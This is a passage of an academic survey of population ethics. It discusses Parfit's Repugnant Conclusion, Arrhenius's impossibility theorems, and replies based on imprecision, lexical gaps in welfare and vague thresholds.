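Non-Elitism makes the difficulty more serious. Suppose we divide the people at 95 into N groups of a million and move from Raised A Plus to B in N stages. At each stage, one person drops from 101 to 99 and a million people rise from 95 to 99. If every stage is an improvement, then B is better than Raised A Plus. So (K) implies that, at some stage, a million gains of 4 do not outweigh one loss of 2. If more people started at 95, there would be even more gains at each stage. Arrhenius allows that comparisons between a few great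 losses and many small gains might be imprecise, but nobody suffers a great loss here, and every gain is larger than the loss.

Arrhenius's other objection concerns Z, the last population in the chain. Parfit distinguished several versions of Z. In Drab Z, lives contain nothing bad and very little that is good. In Roller-Coaster Z, they contain all the best things found in A, but also so much that is bad that they are barely worth living. Arrhenius's example is a life that is splendid for sixty years and then full of horrible suffering for twenty. Parfit set Roller-Coaster Z aside, but a chain from A to this version involves no loss of the best things, so the conflict he relied on seems not to arise.

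Arrhenius, crediting Tim Campbell, argues that we cannot accept the conclusion for Roller-Coaster Z alone. Suppose some Roller-Coaster Z is better than A. Now take a Drab Z of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off, though still barely above the neutral level. By Egalitarian Dominance, this Drab Z is better than the Roller-Coaster Z, and by transitivity it is better than A. One might object that no such drab life is better than a roller-coaster life worth living. But a roller-coaster life in which the suffering slightly outweighs the good is surely worse than the drab one, and a few extra happy days could make it just worth living without making it better than every drab life.

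This argument is persuasive if nothing else makes the chain to Roller-Coaster Z imprecise. A defender could look for imprecision in how great goods weigh against great suffering, much as Thornley does within single lives. But that imprecision would have a different source from the loss of the best things, and it too would have to persist however many people were added.

### Imprecision that survives any number

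Arrhenius says that even if it is imprecise whether one person's slight loss outweighs another's similar gain, the imprecision should end once enough people gain. Non-Elitism requires only that some number of people be enough. Imprecision that persists however many people gain is greedy, like the incomparability produced by a range of critical levels.

Parfit must hold that at some step no number of extra people is enough, because otherwise the chain would reach Z. In ordinary cases of imprecise equality, enough improvement does make one option better, as when a writer's career becomes successful enough to be better than the doctor's. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, asks why we could not likewise improve each population until it is better than the one before, and then run the argument again. A defender of Parfit has to reply that adding people is the only improvement available,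 since raising their welfare would undo the step down in welfare, and that adding people is never enough. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, calls this kind of incomparability "persistent". He concedes that it is highly atypical, but thinks we can explain it if opposing preferences are permissible.

Hájek and Rabinowicz develop this explanation. They call one population *almost* better than another if nearly all, but not all, permissible rankings put it higher. On their proposal, at least some populations in the chain are only almost better than the ones before them. People easily mistake "almost better" for "better", which explains why each step looks like an improvement. Unlike "better than", "almost better than" is not transitive.

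A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that each permissible ranking has a threshold and ranks populations first by the number of lives at or above it, using total welfare to break ties. Let the permissible thresholds be the 41 whole numbers from 30 to 70. At the step from level 50 to level 49, the ranking with threshold 50 puts the smaller population higher, however large the other is. The other 40 rankings put the larger population higher if it is large enough. Every step from 70 down to 29 has one such exception, a different ranking each time, so the incomparability is persistent. At steps above or below that range, all 41 rankings put the larger population higher if it is large enough. Excellent lives at level 100 are still better than any number of barely good lives at level 1, because all 41 rankings agree on that comparison.

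This seems the best answer available to Parfit, and it makes (K) unnecessary for the levels he chose, since 101, 99 and 95 are all above every threshold. But it still conflicts with Non-Elitism. If one person falls from 50 to 49 while a trillion rise from 20 to 49, the result is only almost better, because it is worse on the ranking with threshold 50. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find this too implausible. A defender has to hold that it is permissible to prefer saving one person from losing one unit of welfare to giving a trillion others 29 units each. The answer explains the persistence only for those who accept this.

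Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that rejecting Dominance Addition instead is also difficult. Suppose that a strong aversion to inequality is permissible, so that improving everyone's life and adding better-off people may make a population only almost better. Let *n* people live at level 50 in the original population. In the unequal population, which we suppose is only almost better than the original, *n* people live at 60 and others at 90. In a third population, as large as the unequal one, everyone lives at 55. The third population is at least as good as the original, since it is just as equal, larger and better for everyone. If the unequal population were better than the third, it would therefore be better than the original, contrary to our supposition. So the unequal population cannot be better than the third, even though everyone in it is better off.

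They also raise a doubt about choice. If all permissible rankings but one favour the larger population, it seems plausible that we ought to choose that population. A chain of claims about what we ought to choose might then lead to Z, even though the chain of claims about what is better does not.

### Short lives and small chances

If imprecision comes only from differences in quality, chains that hold quality fixed should be precise. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, applies this to Parfit's Short-Lived Z. Suppose its members live for one minute, with experiences exactly like those in A. The chain from A to Short-Lived Z changes only the length and number of lives, so a large enough Short-Lived Z should be better than A. Parfit thought this conclusion significantly less repugnant than the Repugnant Conclusion. But if we then add a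 hundred drab years to each life and spread the minute of ecstasy through them, we take nothing away and add something worth having, so the new population should be better still. It should therefore also be better than A, although its lives differ from those in Drab Z by only one minute of ecstasy.

The argument is weakest in claiming that quality stays the same. Fanciullo suggests imagining each minute as a slice of a full life, memories included. That may preserve the experience, but Parfit's best things include friendships and achievements, and no one can bring up a child in a minute, even if they seem to remember doing so. The argument therefore works better against a life of pure ecstasy than against the lives Parfit valued most.

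The assumption that value never diminishes causes a different problem. Fanciullo mentions an objection, explored by Karsten Klint Jensen in 2008, that lexical views are sometimes inconsistent. Suppose that a thousand excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but that one excellent life is not better than *m* drab ones. If extra lives keep their full value, we would expect the second comparison to scale up, so that a thousand excellent lives are not better than 1,000*m* drab ones, which contradicts the first supposition. To restore consistency, one must hold that a single excellent life is better than any number of drab ones, which is much more extreme than the view Parfit stated. Calling the original pair imprecisely equal does not help if imprecise comparisons scale up in the same way.

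Chang also objects that a lexical view cannot explain what is wrong with some chains. Her example starts with 1,000 people living upper-class lives. Each step adds one person and slightly lowers everyone's welfare, until 1,050 people live lower-class lives. The last population seems worse than the first, though lexical superiority cannot explain why, because enough lower-class lives would be better than the first population. But we do not need a lexical view to doubt that every step is an improvement. If the first lives are at level 100 and we go by total welfare, fifty extra people can make up for a fall to about 95 and no further.

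Thomas's objection from risk compares a certain improvement on Z, such as a great many more drab lives, with a gamble that gives a one-in-a-million chance of A and otherwise leaves Z as it is. If the gamble is at least as good however large the improvement, a minute chance of excellence can match any certain benefit to drab populations. If instead a large enough improvement is always better than the gamble, each improved Z can replace the previous one as the gamble's fallback, and the overall chance of A grows with each round. After fourteen million rounds, some vast drab population is better than a gamble with more than a 99.9999% chance of A.

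Parfit refused to put values on a scale, so he need not compare expected values and could call the certain improvement and the gamble imprecisely equally good. But this imprecision would have to persist however many drab lives we add, and the same argument applies to a chance of one in a trillion.

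## Thomas on gaps between welfare levels and vague thresholds

Parfit and the defenders of a range of critical levels accept that finitely many slight losses lead from an excellent life to a barely good one, and they look for a step where the comparison fails. Thomas (2018) argues in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* that there may be no such chain. Small Steps, the assumption that there is one, is a substantive claim about welfare, and four of Arrhenius's six theorems depend on it. The other two rely directly on Inequality Aversion, which Thomas also rejects. If Small Steps is true, Thomas's fallback is that the chain breaks at a vague threshold.

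### A theory with a gap

Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), which includes a draft of the article, illustrates the gap with total lexic utilitarianism. On this theory, a welfare level is a pair of whole numbers, which we can think of as amounts of love and money. A life with more love is always better, and money matters only when love is equal. To compare populations, we add up the love and the money separately and rank the totals in the same way. The neutral level is (0, 0). Barely good lives have some money but no love, while a life at (1, 0) is already excellent.

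The Repugnant Conclusion is false on this theory, because one person at (1, 0) is better than a trillion people at (0, 2), who have no love. Yet the theory satisfies the Quantity Condition, provided that a loss counts as slight only if it leaves love unchanged. For example, 1,001 people at (5, 3) are better than 1,000 people at (5, 20), since they have 5,005 units of love rather than 5,000. Where there is no love, extra people make up for lost money. A thousand people at (0, 20) have 20,000 units of money, and 6,667 people at (0, 3) have 20,001.

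Non-Elitism holds too. If one person falls from (5, 20) to (5, 13), they lose seven units of money. Anyone who rises to (5, 13) gains at least one unit of money, or some love, so eight such gains are enough to outweigh the loss.

Small Steps fails. Taking money away from a life at (1, 0) leads to (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on, but never to (0, 2). Containing so little love doesn't make (1, 0) close to neutral, because "love" is only a label and infinitely many levels lie between (0, 0) and (1, 0). Thomas points out that single numbers could represent the levels just as well. For example, we could number the loveless lives ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on as their money increases, and (1, 0), (1, −1) and (1, −2) as 2, 1½ and 1⅓. The loveless lives approach 1 from below and the lives with love approach it from above, so no finite number of slight reductions leads from the lives with love to the loveless ones.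 The chain to the Repugnant Conclusion therefore can't be built, so this view doesn't reject any step in it.

Arrhenius supports Small Steps by arguing that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two. He takes the alternative to be that there is always a further level between any two levels, and finds this improbable. Total lexic utilitarianism fits neither description, because each level has a next one up, with one more unit of money, but some levels are infinitely many steps apart. Arrhenius also suggests that we could pick out a set of levels separated by finitely many slight differences and run the proof on those. Thomas thinks this only restates Small Steps.

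Thomas uses total lexic utilitarianism, without defending it as the true theory, to argue that denying Small Steps may be surprising but is hardly repugnant. This matters because the theorems were supposed to show that every theory has a repugnant implication.

### Inequality Aversion

Total lexic utilitarianism violates Inequality Aversion. If ten people fall from (1, 0) to (0, 2) while a crowd rises from (0, 1) to (0, 2), all the love is lost, and on this theory no amount of money makes up for it. Thomas denies that this shows any lack of concern for equality. Ordinary total utilitarianism satisfies the condition, yet the two theories have the same attitude to inequality, since both count a unit of welfare equally whoever gets it. So the condition must test for something other than concern for equality.

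The theorems use only the order of welfare levels, but whether a theory is egalitarian depends on the size of the differences between them. Suppose a total utilitarian adds up level numbers, and levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to 1, 4 and 9 units of welfare. Two people at levels 1 and 3 then count the same as two people at level 2, although the unequal pair has ten units in total and the equal pair has eight. The theory therefore favours equality on this scale. It would be neutral if the levels were evenly spaced, even though their order would be the same.

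Thomas doubts that the condition would be plausible even under another name. It implies that barely perceptible benefits, if enough people receive them, can make up for the loss of all real joy in the world, which Thomas finds false or at best unclear.

Arrhenius has two arguments for Inequality Aversion. The first, which he takes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, starts from the principle that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. Total lexic utilitarianism satisfies that principle if we total welfare as that view does, so the principle implies Inequality Aversion only if ordinary numbers measure welfare. Even then, we need a reason to care about the total. Thomas compares total welfare to the total weight of a pile of coins, which is a poor guide to what the coins are worth. Arrhenius's better argument derives Inequality Aversion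 from Non-Elitism, but it requires Small Steps.

### How slight is slight?

Thomas also suspects that the Quantity Condition gets its appeal from a weaker claim, the Tradeoff Condition. Under the Tradeoff Condition, a large enough increase in numbers can make up for a sufficiently small loss of welfare, but how small the loss must be can depend on the size of the population. The Quantity Condition requires the same threshold for every population.

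A rule of Ng's shows the difference. It gives *n* people with average welfare *a* the value

(1 − 0.99ⁿ) × *a*.

As *n* grows, the multiplier approaches 1, so the value of a population at a given level approaches that level but never reaches it. Ten people at level 100 have a value of about 9.6, so a large enough population at any level above 9.6 is better. A thousand people at level 100 have a value of about 99.996. A fall to level 99.997 is slight enough for a larger population to make up for it, since 1,119 people at that level are better, but no number of people at level 99 would be better. Ng's rule therefore satisfies the Tradeoff Condition and Small Steps while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

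In large populations, however, the rule behaves like average utilitarianism and shares its familiar problem. Adding one person at −100 to the thousand people at 100 lowers the value to about 99.8, whereas adding a thousand people at level 1 lowers it to 50.5. On this rule, then, it is better to add the tormented life than the mildly good ones.

Thomas credits Broome with first raising this kind of worry. It is closely related to the "continuum fallacy", Broome's name for the mistake he found in Parfit's argument. Broome considers, for each population size, how low people's welfare could be while their population remained better than a given population of excellent lives. This boundary may keep falling forever as the population grows but level off well above lives barely worth living. On Ng's rule, it levels off at about 99.996 for the thousand people at 100.

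Broome attributes the fallacy to swapping the order of "for every population" and "there is some loss". An arrow in flight always has some distance left to cover, but there is no single distance that it always has left, so it reaches the target. Broome doubts that our intuitions are sensitive to such a subtle difference.

Arrhenius's theorem does not involve this mistake, and levelling off does not remove the awkward step. If we fix a list of welfare levels in advance, with tiny gaps between them, one step must cross the line where the boundary levels off, and no number of extra people can make up for the loss of welfare at that step. Broome accepts this and is not troubled by it. He can add that the line falls in different places for different starting populations, so no welfare level is special in itself.

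Arrhenius and Carlson also point out to Broome that physics has not ruled out smallest units of time. If time does come in such units, welfare might too, and Parfit's original argument would be valid. Broome replies that such a discovery could not matter to ethics. The boundary could follow almost the same course and become flat only at population sizes far larger than the world could reach. Parfit's premise would then be strictly false, but true for all practical purposes.

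### The case for Small Steps

Thomas does not want the answer to the theorems to rest entirely on denying Small Steps, and gives a better argument for Small Steps than Arrhenius does. Suppose that only pleasure and pain matter. An excellent life consists of a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute. A drab life consists of one minute of the same pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. We can get from the first life to the second by shortening the pleasure one millisecond at a time. That takes about three trillion steps, and each is surely slight. We could also keep the pleasure fixed and gradually lower the chance of getting it.

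For total lexic utilitarianism to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion here, the first life must contain more love than the second. Love comes in whole units, so some single millisecond must be worth at least one unit of love, and therefore more than any amount of money. It is hard to see why a gap should appear even if an excellent life also requires friendships or achievements, because these too can be slightly shorter or less successful.

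### A vague threshold

If Small Steps is true, some condition in the theorems must be rejected, and Thomas uses vagueness to make rejecting it easier to accept. In the thesis's toy model, welfare levels are whole numbers, lives above some level S are very good, and lives below −S are very bad. We rank populations by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, and use total welfare to break ties. The value of S is vague, and we can take its sharpenings to be the 80 whole numbers from 11 to 90.

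Suppose a chain runs from level 100 down to level 1 in steps of one unit. At the step from 51 to 50, a large enough population at 50 is better than any given population at 51 on 79 sharpenings. The step fails on the remaining sharpening, where S is 50, because a single life at 51 is better than any number at 50. Each step between 91 and 11 fails on exactly one sharpening, a different one each time, and the other steps never fail. It is therefore determinate that some step fails, but no particular step determinately fails. The Repugnant Conclusion is determinately false, because lives at 100 are above S and lives at 1 are below it on every sharpening.

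The arithmetic is close to that of the model in which several rankings are permissible, but the relation between the two populations at the broken step is different. One is better than the other, though it is indeterminate which, so they are not incomparable.

Non-Elitism, like the Quantity Condition, has no determinate counterexamples, but Inequality Aversion still fails outright. If ten people fall from welfare level 100 to 2 while any number of others rise from 1 to 2, ten very good lives are lost on every sharpening. Thomas accepts this, having already argued that the condition has little to recommend it.

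Vagueness is supposed to explain why each step looks like an improvement. A claim that is true on 79 of 80 sharpenings is nearly true, and we may be bad at telling nearly true claims from true ones. We can rely on such claims in short arguments. Ten steps down from level 91, a large enough population is still better than the original on 70 of the 80 sharpenings, but after 80 steps it is better on none.

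Arrhenius questioned whether this is enough, since each new population seems *much* better than the last. Thomas answers that how much better a population is and how close it is to being determinately better are separate matters. If the number of people doubles at the step from 51 to 50, the larger population has twice as many very good lives whenever S is below 50, so it can be nearly true that this population is much better.

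### Is the chain a sorites?

The model draws on a comparison with the sorites paradox. Suppose a thousand people stand in line, each a millimetre shorter than the one before. If the first is tall, and a millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, then the last is tall too, at barely a metre. Nobody accepts this conclusion. Thomas puts the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion in the same form. Call a welfare level *G* if enough lives at that level would be better than some given population of excellent lives. The second-highest level in the chain is *G*. If one level is *G*, the next one down seems to be *G* as well. So the lowest level is *G*, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

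Parfit dismissed the comparison with a sorites because each step in a sorites is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in his chain is supposed to make things better. Larry Temkin, who thinks such chains show that "better than" is not transitive, has a subtler objection. The line of people in the sorites moves gradually from tall to short, but the populations in the chain seem to get better and better and then end up worse than the first, as if passing taller and taller people led to a short one.

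Thomas argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (2021) that both objections prove too much. Say that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity. A slightly less intense pleasure always seems to outdo the one before if it lasts long enough, just as each population seems better than the last. Since "outdoes" is transitive, repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a barely noticeable pleasure outdoes an ecstatic one. This is false, since a barely noticeable pleasure is never ecstatic, and the argument fails because "ecstatic" is vague.

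Temkin's objection also leaves out a gradual change. In the toy model, a large enough population at level 60 is better than the original population at 100 on 49 sharpenings. At level 59 the number is 48, and it keeps falling by one at each step until it reaches zero at level 11. The appeal to vagueness requires this number to shrink, but doesn't require the populations to get determinately worse.

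Broome objects that a sorites need not involve vagueness. Suppose each coin in a row is too close in weight to the next for any scales to tell them apart. It seems that if one coin is above the average weight, so is the next, yet "above the average weight" is precise. Broome thinks that the chain of populations likewise has a sharp break in a place we can't identify. Thomas had written that vagueness could "soften the blow" of giving up a step, and Broome replies that there is no blow to soften. The coin example does show that an argument's sorites form doesn't establish that vagueness is involved. But we don't know the coins' weights, whereas we know every welfare level and number of people in the chain. Vagueness therefore still seems the more natural explanation of the chain, though not the only possible one.

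Thomas also claims an advantage over parity. If two populations are on a par, neither is favoured, so parity alone does not explain why the larger one looks better. A defender of parity can add vagueness, or the idea of being "almost better", to explain this.

### The charge of elitism

Suppose one person's welfare falls from 51 to 50 while a trillion people's welfare rises from 20 to 50. If the threshold S is 50, this change makes things worse. Thomas offers two ways to understand the threshold and denies that either is elitist.

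On one reading, crossing the threshold matters a great deal to the person who crosses it, much as John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are worth more than any quantity of others. Thomas admits that this is hard to believe when the two lives differ only by a grain of chocolate or a ten-second headache, though vagueness means that we should have little confidence that the threshold falls just there. On this reading, the one person's loss is large, so the step is not slight, and the vague threshold seems to be another gap in welfare, with a vague location.

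On the other reading, crossing the threshold matters to the value of the population but not much to the person. Thomas replies that this is a concern for sufficiency, not for the well-off. If we can give the same benefit to someone above the threshold or someone below it, it is never better to give it to the person above. This is true, but it doesn't address cases where everyone starts at or below the threshold. If S is 50, then on this view raising one person from 50 to 51 is better than raising a trillion people from 20 to 50. Non-Elitism was meant to exclude exactly this verdict, even if the motive for it is not elitist.

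Arrhenius objects to vague critical levels on the grounds that vagueness is plausible only where we hesitate. The objection applies here too, because hardly anyone hesitates over the trillion people. Thomas can answer it better than Broome could, because only one sharpening in 80 gives the unwelcome verdict, whereas a large part of the range does in the cases that cause problems for a vague critical level.

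### Risk and other objections to lexical views

Thomas is pessimistic about the toy models because the argument against Parfit from small chances of an excellent population also applies to them. If we rank gambles by the expected number of very good lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of one more life at 100 is better than any certain benefit to people in drab lives. Vagueness about the threshold doesn't change this, since 100 is above it on every sharpening.

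Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* raises an objection that does not involve risk. If a series of slight differences connects any two lives, a lexical view implies either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that the ranking of populations is radically incomplete. The vague threshold view implies the first, because on every sharpening one life just above S is better than any number at S. But Thornley argues that views without lexical superiority face a similar dilemma. On total utilitarianism, for instance, one life at level 1 is better than any number at level 0. So the dilemma is not much of a reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion instead. Still, a break at zero has an obvious explanation, since lives stop being good there, and nothing comparable happens at S.

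Baker grants that lexical views can satisfy the conditions of Arrhenius's central theorem, but objects to how they let good and bad lives outweigh each other. In the toy model, for example, adding a trillion lives at −10 along with a single life at 100 makes a population determinately better, because lives at −10 are not very bad on any sharpening.

Denying Small Steps also fails to solve the problem once risk is involved. OOC DTP's *Elliott Thornley publishes two papers on population axiology* summarises Thornley's further result that every ranking of gambles over populations has some counterintuitive implication, whether or not Small Steps is true. Total lexic utilitarianism illustrates this. Even if there is a gap between excellent and drab lives, we can reduce someone's chance of an excellent life by one in a million at a time. If we rank gambles by expected love first, then taking the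 last one-in-a-million chance from one person is worse than denying a little more money to any number of others. Almost every choice that affects who will exist involves risk, so a theory that works only when outcomes are certain is of limited use.

Arrhenius has said little in print about the gap. In his paper on Parfit and conflicts of value, he leaves Small Steps for another occasion, and in 2025 Broome still listed Arrhenius's long-announced book on population ethics as forthcoming.
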